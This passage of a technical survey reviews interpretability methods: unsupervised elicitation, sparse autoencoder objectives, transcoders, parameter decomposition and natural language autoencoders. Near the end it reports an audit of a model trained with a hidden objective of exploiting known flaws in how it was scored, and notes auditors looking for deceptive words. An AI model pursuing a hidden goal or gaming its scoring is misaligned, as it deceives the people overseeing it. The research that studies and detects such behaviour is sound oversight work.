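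ICM works only if the model already has a suitable concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which they defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task would lead a model to use that rule instead of its usual concept of a good poem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why ICM and related methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for the answers with the shortest description under the pretrained model. This preference would favour true answers when they are the simplest to describe, but a widespread misconception could also have a short description.

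### Simpler methods and harder tests

Some of ICM's success may come from easy datasets. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Reusing the model's own answers as examples in the next round, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100%.

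They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label exactly when their correct labels matched. If a model labels one answer false with high confidence, the rule can reveal that several others are false too. So ICM's near tie with correct labels on this dataset is weak evidence for an unsupervised method. When the researchers ran the published code on comparing replies, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and nobody would know when to stop without correct labels.

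In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and the simpler alternative to ICM under less favourable conditions. In one test, the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a professor's answer, which was right only half the time. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and Cluster-Norm did not noticeably help. Extra punctuation or a change of tense, which are probably less prominent to the model, reduced accuracy much less. When the methods were used to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all of them gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

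Most of the methods also gave predictions that were about as confident for political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as for maths. Combining several probes, or adding some labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

The last test was to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe, as an auditor's data might be. None of the unsupervised methods exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

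## Objectives that reweight or restructure reconstruction

Several methods still train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations, but add a term to the loss, restrict the dictionary, or change which activations it reconstructs. Each targets a particular fault, such as absorption or the large share of latents for words and punctuation. Reducing that fault doesn't necessarily bring the latents closer to the network's features. Interpretability scores aren't enough to show whether it does, since Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same score from decoder directions kept close to random ones. A better score is therefore stronger evidence if it comes with a random control or a test against known features.

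### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, is mainly a remedy for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several reconstructions at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat x_{1:m}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the values of $m$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions and have to do one of them alone, so training favours latents there that are useful on many inputs.

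The earlier example of "starts with S" and "short" shows why this protects general latents. The two features have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1 on the word "short". Suppose the general latent is in the first group and the specific one is in a later group. If the general latent fires on "short", the first group reconstructs $a_S$ but not $a_{\text{short}}$, for a squared error of 1. If the specific latent absorbs this case, the first group reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. The full dictionary can be exact either way, so absorption adds 1 to the reconstruction loss. It also cuts the sparsity penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. In an ordinary autoencoder, absorption lowers the total loss for any positive $\lambda$.

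Two latents in the same group get no such protection, because every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other. The first group is also a small dictionary, which makes it prone to hedging. When the first group has to reconstruct "short" alone, the reconstruction is slightly better if the general latent's direction includes a little of $a_{\text{short}}$. Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. A standard autoencoder's general latents stopped firing when more specific features were present, while the Matryoshka autoencoder's kept firing. The Matryoshka autoencoder's directions closely matched the true ones but included small amounts of other features, as expected from hedging.

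On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. Information about a word's first letter was typically in one latent per letter instead of three. The Matryoshka autoencoder explained slightly less variance, 70% instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0s, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions harmed its predictions about equally with either design. Most of the Matryoshka autoencoder's scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

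A low absorption rate could also come from a poor dictionary, since a dictionary without specific latents has nothing to absorb the general ones. Tests the method was not designed for are therefore more informative. In one, the researchers removed the latents linked to one class of texts and checked whether only the classifier for that class got worse. In another, they removed latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to recognise professions. The Matryoshka autoencoder beat six other designs on both tests, and its interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's.

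It did no better than the other designs at recovering chess positions, and slightly worse at high L0. Its results on artificial data with known features were mixed. Bussmann and colleagues compared it only with other trained autoencoders, so it isn't known how much of its advantage would remain over autoencoders with random parts.

Changing the weights in the loss gives better evidence of what the nesting itself does. Giving the smaller groups less weight improved the model's predictions from the reconstructions but made absorption worse. Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly but worsened predictions and interpretability scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not ensure that different training runs reuse the same latents.

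### Constraints on directions

Absorption and combined latents such as "blue square" give a dictionary overlapping directions, so one could instead penalise the overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains a TopK autoencoder with the loss

$$\frac{\|\hat x-x\|_2}{\|x\|_2}+\lambda\sum_{i\le j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The terms with $i=j$ depend only on the directions' lengths, and the others measure overlap. In the example above, the latent that absorbs "starts with S" has the direction $(a_S+a_{\text{short}})/\sqrt2$. Its dot product with $a_S$ is about 0.71, which adds $0.5\lambda$ to the loss. The correct pair of directions adds nothing for overlap.

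The penalty is less suitable when the network's own features overlap. If a model represents "Einstein" with a direction close to the one for "scientist", the penalty pushes the two latents away from the correct directions. A low penalty also doesn't show that a dictionary is meaningful, because random dictionaries score close to the minimum. For 65,536 unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared dot product between two vectors is at least about 0.00042, and random vectors average 0.00043.

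Bussmann and colleagues found that the dictionary directions of Matryoshka autoencoders overlapped less than those of other designs. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions, it explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. They take these results as a sign that fewer latents combine several concepts. That may be right, but random directions would also overlap little.

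*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a similar penalty with nesting. Its top-level latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. The penalty pushes each one's encoder template towards right angles with the decoder directions of the others, to avoid having several latents for the same concept, such as "dog". The paper reports that the penalty greatly reduced the number of dead latents, a useful effect but not the intended one.

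*Archetypal SAE* (2025) ties directions to the data to make dictionaries for vision models more stable, since ordinary ones change a great deal with the random seed. Each decoder direction has to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i,\qquad w_{ji}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_{ji}=1 .$$

A relaxed version allows small departures from this average. In one example, it had separate latents for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, while an unconstrained TopK autoencoder found coarser concepts.

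The constraint rules out directions far from anything the network produces, which limits how much separate runs can differ. But dictionaries can be stable without having learned anything, since runs that all used the same frozen set of random directions would agree perfectly. Tying directions to real activations is a more sensible restriction, but the average of many activations may mix several features, so stable latents still need a separate test of whether the network uses them.

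### Weighting the error

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an autoencoder can recover the strengths of a network's features. They write the activation as $x=Af$, where the columns of $A$ are the features' directions and $f$ lists their strengths. They study an autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode, with no offsets. If the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, one of the best solutions uses the true directions and gives the code

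$$\hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top A f).$$

This code can be badly wrong even when the directions are right. Suppose three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. Those two nearly cancel, leaving 0.2, so the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, but the strongest feature now has a lower value than the weakest, and the third is missing. With three directions 120 degrees apart, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0.

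Some of this loss would occur under any training objective. When two features cancel, the activation contains only their difference, so strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as strengths of 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues also prove that the autoencoder recovers the features exactly when they are so sparse that almost no input has more than one. This solution is unique if the autoencoder has as many latents as there are features.

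For less sparse features, they propose weighting the coordinates of the activation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\gamma_i^2\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2 .$$

Under their theory, coordinates in which several features interfere should get smaller weights. Nobody knows which coordinates those are in a real network, so they assume that polysemantic coordinates vary less and set each weight $\gamma_i$ to the coordinate's variance. On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, this weighting recovered the features' strengths more accurately when features were not very sparse, with about the same reconstruction error. On Pythia 160M, it raised the automated interpretability score in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

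The results on artificial data are better evidence because the features are known. The higher scores on Pythia could mean that the latents are closer to real features or only that they became simpler to describe, and the comparison had no random control. Weighting by variance also strengthens the bias of squared error towards large features. If one coordinate has twice the variance of another and the autoencoder misses the same share of both, the first adds twice as much to the unweighted loss but eight times as much to the weighted loss. In models with massive activations, a few coordinates could get nearly all the weight.

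In a further experiment, on an image network trained without labels, Cui and colleagues weighted each coordinate by the share of its top images that belonged to a single class, then judged the latents by the same measure. The weighting therefore uses labels, and the evaluation tests the method on what it was designed to improve.

Choosing the training text reweights inputs rather than coordinates. Muhamed and colleagues used this approach to capture rare physics terms, with extra training on general text as a control. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and compared them with the general Gemma Scope dictionaries. The clinical dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors, and a linear function of the activation could predict less of that error. By the reasoning of Engels and colleagues, this suggests that fewer features were missing. The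 result is plausible, but it is close to what the training optimised. A clinical dictionary also loses coverage of other subjects.

### Rewarding latents that persist

An ordinary autoencoder treats each token separately, although the subject of a text usually lasts for many tokens. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use this to separate meaning from syntax. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level features and, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder, make this group reconstruct activations on its own. They then add a loss that rewards these latents for staying similar from one token to the next. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code for a token in text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the added loss for a batch of $N$ texts is

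$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles reversed.

The denominator prevents the latents from staying the same everywhere, so they have to change between texts but not within them. With two texts, the loss is about 0.37 if a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 to that of the previous token in its own text and 0.1 to that of the token from the other text. If every token had the same code, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to about 0.69.

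Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on tokens from exam questions to find out what the latents represent. The probes predicted the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal autoencoders did considerably better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK ones on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal autoencoders explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for BatchTopK, and all three designs had an interpretability score of 0.83.

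The second task is close to what the added loss rewards, so the gain on subjects is more informative. When the researchers replaced the loss with a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens, accuracy in a smaller model fell by 0.07 for subjects and 0.10 for identifying the question. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. The objective therefore partly determines which information the dictionary makes easy to find.

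The method didn't reduce absorption. Temporal autoencoders scored 0.24 and Matryoshka autoencoders 0.22, a small difference compared with the variation in the results. The method did help with steering. Across 30 concepts, amplifying high-level latents changed the subject of the model's text and kept the text coherent over a wider range of strengths. Strongly amplifying Matryoshka latents often made the model repeat a token.

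Bhalla and colleagues also compared the answers that people had preferred and rejected in a dataset for training safer chatbots. Latents for crime and violence were more active in rejected answers, as expected. So were latents for formal language and quotations, which led the researchers to notice that rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for preferred answers. This discovery is useful even without evidence that the model uses the latents, because the length difference is real whatever they represent.

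### Separating what the context predicts

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual loss implicitly assumes each token's code is drawn independently from the same distribution, because it adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for each token. In two language models, however, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. The number of dimensions needed to describe activations also grew as a text went on, which conflicts with a fixed limit on the number of active latents.

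They prove that if the budget is no larger than the number of dimensions along which activations vary locally, an accurate autoencoder must switch between sets of latents even for nearby activations. This gives one reason autoencoders tile a curved shape instead of capturing it.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, *temporal feature analysis*, splits each activation into two perpendicular parts. An attention mechanism predicts the first part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code represents the rest. The first part should capture slow-moving information about the context, and the second should capture new information. They report that the predictable part separates a story into events and correctly parses "garden path" sentences, such as "The old man the boat", which readers tend to misread at first, while ordinary autoencoders did poorly on these tasks. Because much of the contextual information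 is in the predictable part and not in a sparse list of latents, researchers have to study its shape and movement as well as label single units.

### Averaging over a turn or passage

A simpler way to favour lasting features is to average the activations before training. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls many ordinary latents "boring" because they track syntax or particular tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an autoencoder on one average activation for each turn in a conversation.

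Suppose a turn has 100 tokens, and one feature has size $s$ on a single token while another has size $s$ on all of them. For an ordinary autoencoder, leaving out the first feature adds $s^2/100$ to the average error per token, and leaving out the second adds $s^2$. If the autoencoder instead reconstructs the turn's average activation, the first feature has size $s/100$, so leaving it out adds only $s^2/10{,}000$, while leaving out the second still adds $s^2$. Averaging therefore makes the brief feature 100 times less valuable relative to the lasting one. This helps the autoencoder find features for tone and subject, but makes it more likely to miss a feature that is active on only a few deceptive words in a long answer, which an auditor may be looking for.

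In one test turn, the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 was wrongly given as 95 instead of 88. The turn-averaged autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had an active latent described as representing incorrect answers to such puzzles. The ordinary autoencoder had latents for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake.

Der and colleagues then tested 2,000 turns. A language model saw only descriptions of the active latents and had to pick the matching turn from ten candidates. It was right 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% of the time with ordinary latents, ranked by their highest value in the turn. But when it judged which list better covered a summary of the turn's subject, style, tone and other general properties, it chose the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time.

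The second test rewards the general properties that averaging is meant to preserve, and the summaries were written to avoid quoting the text. The result also depended on the judge. When the opening of the judge's answer was supplied, which is a common technique, the same model's preferences were no better than chance, but two set-ups with another model also favoured averaging. A measure based on text embeddings gave the same ranking, 0.663 against 0.617.

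Ordinary dictionaries also contained some high-level latents. When the researchers compared answers written with and without an instruction to be evil, they found latents for harmful personas in both kinds of autoencoder. For made-up facts, the latent that increased most in the turn-averaged dictionary was for declining to predict the future, nearly the opposite behaviour. Part of the advantage of averaging is therefore that researchers have a shorter list to read, rather than access to concepts that other dictionaries lack.

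Averaging over turns also made the network's computation harder to study. Der and colleagues estimated how strongly latents in one turn affect latents in later layers, then tested the estimates by changing activations. The estimates were less accurate for turn-averaged latents than for ordinary ones. An autoencoder that reconstructed both single tokens and averages accounted for more of the model's computation than either the ordinary or the turn-averaged autoencoder. Its error on single tokens was only slightly higher than the ordinary autoencoder's (0.167 against 0.162).

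None of these comparisons includes an untrained network, which would be an especially useful control here. Even if a network only assigned each word a fixed random list of numbers, the average of these lists over a passage would reflect how often each word occurred. Word frequencies reveal a lot about a passage's subject, so an autoencoder could find latents for cooking or finance in a network that had learned nothing about either subject.

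Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and their tests partly separate meaning from wording. One version had to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage instead of reconstructing its own. Given a passage, this version ranked another from the same document among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, even though the two shared few words. The temporal autoencoder did so 64.1% of the time. However, this test is close to the task the neighbour-predicting version was trained on.

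For a harder test, the researchers took passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, and rewrote them to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The latent from the version that rebuilt its own average still detected 66% of the passages, while latents from the BatchTopK and temporal autoencoders detected under 5%. The temporal autoencoder had been the best at detecting reasoning in the original texts. Its latents stayed active across tokens but evidently still depended on particular words.

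## Objectives aimed at what the network computes

Nesting dictionaries or averaging activations changes which patterns an autoencoder tends to learn, but the autoencoder is still trained to reproduce activations, which may contain patterns that later layers don't use. Braun, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) that an autoencoder may therefore learn more about the structure of the data than about what the network computes.

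Suppose a reconstruction differs from the real activation by a small error $e$, and a researcher runs the rest of the network on the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones, and it is zero when they are identical. For small errors it is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,e^\top F e,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. Take a two-dimensional activation with sensitivities of 0 and 4. An error of 1 along the first dimension adds 1 to the squared error but leaves the predictions unchanged. An error of 0.5 along the second adds only 0.25 to the squared error, but it gives a divergence of 0.5. Training on squared error gives priority to the first mistake, while training on the divergence corrects only the second.

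### Preserving the predictions

Braun and colleagues trained *end-to-end* autoencoders on the divergence. They replaced the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the network with its weights fixed, and minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\,\|z\|_1,$$

where $y$ and $\hat y$ are the original and altered predictions, $z$ is the sparse code and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The table compares three autoencoders for the middle of GPT-2 small that damage its predictions by similar amounts.

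| Trained to preserve | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The autoencoder trained only on predictions needed less than half as many active latents as the ordinary one. But it had much larger errors at every later layer, so the network was reaching similar predictions through different computations. Its latents also varied a great deal with the random seed, while those of the ordinary autoencoder were fairly stable. The two-dimensional example suggests one reason. If the predictions don't depend on the first dimension, training on predictions doesn't determine how far the latents point along it.

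The autoencoder in the last row has an extra term in its loss, the squared error at all later layers. The extra term brought the later activations almost as close to the originals as ordinary training did, and made the latents stable across seeds. The autoencoder's automated interpretability scores were at least as good as those of ordinary autoencoders, but training took two to three and a half times as long. A latent's effects on the output also no longer provide the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued, because the autoencoder has already learned from the output.

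Autoencoders may get most of the gain without full end-to-end training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained autoencoders on squared error and added the divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, at most a tenth of a typical training run. This removed 20% to 50% of the damage to predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, the method took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at an L0 of 40, 80 or 160, but did worse at an L0 of 20.

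Small adjustments to the network or to the autoencoder's output gave similar gains, and combining them with the short fine-tune added very little. Karvonen infers that ordinary autoencoders share an error that is easy to correct. If so, much of the benefit of end-to-end training comes from correcting latents already found by training on squared error, rather than finding different ones. Tests with known concepts gave mixed results. For example, fine-tuned ReLU autoencoders did better on sparse probing and RAVEL but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier.

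### Weighting directions by their effect

Training can also take account of later layers with less computation by using gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. *Gradient SAEs* use them when choosing which latents may fire. Suppose one latent has a value of 5 and the output changes by 0.01 per unit of it, while another has a value of 1 and the output changes by 0.5 per unit. A TopK autoencoder with room for one latent keeps the first because its value is larger. A Gradient SAE multiplies value by gradient, which gives 0.05 and 0.5, so it keeps the second.

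However, gradients describe only the effects of small changes. If a network is almost certain that the next word is "Paris", slightly weakening any latent that supports "Paris" barely affects the prediction. Each of these latents therefore has a gradient near zero, even if removing several would change the answer.

*Jacobian SAEs* are trained for sparse connections as well as sparse codes. They use one autoencoder for a layer's input and another for its output, and penalise the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents. If most of these derivatives are near zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and a person can trace how the layer computes it. But this is useful only if the person can understand the latents at both ends, which the penalty doesn't ensure.

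The *unsupervised steering vectors* that Andrew Mack and Alex Turner proposed in 2024 drop reconstruction altogether. In simplified form, the method looks for a vector $v$ of fixed length $R$ that changes a later layer as much as possible:

$$\max_{\|v\|=R}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\|h(x+v)-h(x)\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the activation at an early layer and $h(x)$ the resulting activation at a later one. A researcher adds the vector while the model writes, and reads the output to find out what the vector does. This could reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for and that ordinary text never triggers.

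For the same reason, a large effect doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction. Suppose values along one direction stay between 0 and 5 on ordinary text, and the later layer changes only when the value exceeds 10, by 100 for each unit above that. Suppose the later layer also changes by 3 per unit along a second direction, at any value. Starting from a value of 2, a push of 15 changes the later layer by 700 along the first direction and by 45 along the second. The search would therefore choose the first direction, even though it has no effect on ordinary text.

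### Imitating a layer

A *transcoder* learns to predict a layer's output from its input, using a few active latents. The layer is usually an MLP. A transcoder has to reproduce only what the layer adds to the residual stream, whereas a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream has to reproduce everything in it, including information that passes through unchanged.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents can contribute to the output of several layers. If $a^{k}$ holds the latents computed at layer $k$, the predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

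$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}.$$

Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty, so the loss still favours frequent and large patterns, but now in the layers' outputs.

The researchers then replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it, which had 10 million latents. They tested the altered model only on prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The two models chose the same next token on 50% of these prompts. Cross-layer transcoders did better on this test than separate transcoders for each layer.

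Half is too low for the replacement to stand in for the model on every prompt. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents work the way the original layers do.

With attention fixed, latents affect one another linearly, and the researchers can graph these effects. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each passes through latents that promote the word's first letter in the correct position. The graph doesn't explain why attention moves this information between tokens. Even after pruning, such graphs often have hundreds of latents and tens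 of thousands of connections.

The researchers test a graph by changing latents in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a latent for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas latent with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence because the answer could have contradicted the latent's label. Ameisen and colleagues found that such tests generally agreed with their graphs across many prompts, with some deviations.

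### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders approximate a layer with a different, simpler function. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the network's own weights into parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each component $c$ measures the input along the direction $v_c$ and adds the direction $u_c$ to the output in proportion. There can be more components than dimensions, so the method can allow for superposition. Ideally, only a few components matter for any one input.

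The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and its more scalable successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, date from 2025. Neither had handled a full language model when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD also trains a small network to estimate each component's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. Its loss has five terms:

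$$\mathcal L=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{random}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The first two penalise changes in the model's predictions when unimportant components are partly or fully removed, either in the most damaging combination a search can find or in random combinations. The third favours using few components on each token, the fourth favours components that matter on few tokens, and the last keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights.

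Testing different combinations matters because components can cancel each other out. If one component adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing either one changes the score by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Testing only joint removal could therefore make both wrongly appear unimportant.

The same requirement discourages splitting. Suppose training replaced one general component with ten nearly identical ones, each marked as important only in its own narrow context. In any one context the other nine should be optional, but switching them back on would make the output about ten times too large and raise the loss. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of live latents in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

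The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 components, of which 205 mattered on an average token. With every component present, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Randomly and partially removing unimportant components raised it to 2.84. The researchers also asked a language model to spot the odd one out among passages that activate a component. On this test, components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored cases of low importance.

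Some components spanned several attention heads. Removing one such component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, a behaviour that researchers often attribute to a single head. Other components seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along $v_c$ or against it.

The method doesn't fully meet its own standard, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components ruins the predictions. A 20-step search for damaging combinations produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, while a 160-step search produced 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches may not be desirable, but nobody has established how much robustness is needed.

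Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took the approach to much larger models, up to Qwen3-8B, though they decomposed one weight matrix at a time. Each of their components shares an on-off switch with a latent in a sparse autoencoder. Training minimises

$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\|r-\hat r\|_2^2,$$

where $y$ is the matrix's output and $r$ an activation from the residual stream. On one matrix in Gemma 2 2B, a language model spotted the odd passage out 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time with VPD's, where guessing gives 20%.

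VPD improved when Cao and colleagues added the first of these two terms to its loss, but still did worse than their method. This suggests that a larger model's final predictions are too indirect a signal for learning about one matrix deep inside it. However, their method gives up part of what distinguished parameter decomposition. It returns to squared error, and it omits the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because including this had mixed or negative effects. They checked some components by editing the weights directly, but training no longer ensures that the components have separate effects on the model's predictions.

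### Using words as the code

Every method so far produces latents, vectors or components that someone has to label. Some newer systems train a language model to interpret the learned representation, or use ordinary text as the representation.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder to compress each activation of Llama 3.1 8B into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second language model received only these concepts, for a stretch of 16 tokens, and had to predict the next 16. The loss is

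$$-\sum_t\log p\big(s_t\mid s_{<t},\,\text{concepts}\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the real next token. This rewards information that predicts the text, whether or not Llama uses it. Huang and colleagues also tried predicting Llama's own output instead, which worked slightly less well.

With fewer than 36 million tokens of training, the concepts had higher automated interpretability scores than the latents of sparse autoencoders. With more training, autoencoders with 50 active latents scored higher. The scores of autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions also levelled off, so prediction may be too easy an objective to keep improving the dictionary.

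After further training, the second model could answer questions about Llama, such as what it assumed about a user. Its answers depend only on the active concepts, which a person can inspect. When Llama refused a harmful request, it typically mentioned the user's safety, while the second model mentioned legal liability, and concepts for liability were active. Liability may therefore have been an unstated reason for the refusals, but confirming this would require suppressing those concepts and checking whether Llama still refused.

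*Natural language autoencoders* replace the list of concepts with a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the activation verbaliser that Anthropic has used in audits, turns an activation $h$ into a text $t$. Another copy, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Together they minimise

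$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(t)\|_2^2 .$$

This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Later, they penalise the verbaliser for straying far from the style of those summaries. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

Editing the text can change the model's behaviour. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, the text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to suggest "mouse", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. In another case, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in text about even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had requested.

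Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the text had captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond to it as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. This could happen even if the original text did not describe a belief.

In an audit of a model with a hidden objective, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the underlying idea of exploiting known flaws in how the model was scored. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it could have recalled some of the relevant knowledge from its own weights instead of finding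 it in the activation. The hint would be useful to an auditor either way.

### Fluent text can be false

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* directly tests whether good reconstruction requires true text. The experimenters trained two systems on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. After training, the systems explained 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively. In the first system, 7.6% of claims about the input text were judged true, compared with 0.7% in the second. The first had started at 21%, so training on reconstruction had made its claims less accurate.

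The false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly and stayed vaguely on topic. A system trained only on the summaries' final paragraphs, which describe the last token, explained 67% of the variance. A few correct details may therefore be enough for good reconstruction, even if the rest of the text is wrong. Training did remove useless additions. When the experimenters ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

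This was a small model trained on little data, and Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. According to figures in the same article, 64% of that system's claims about themes were true, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other means.

The experiment supports Šekrst and Geld's main argument that a text can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. A reader can check the text's claims about the input against the input itself, but has no similar reference for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor wants.

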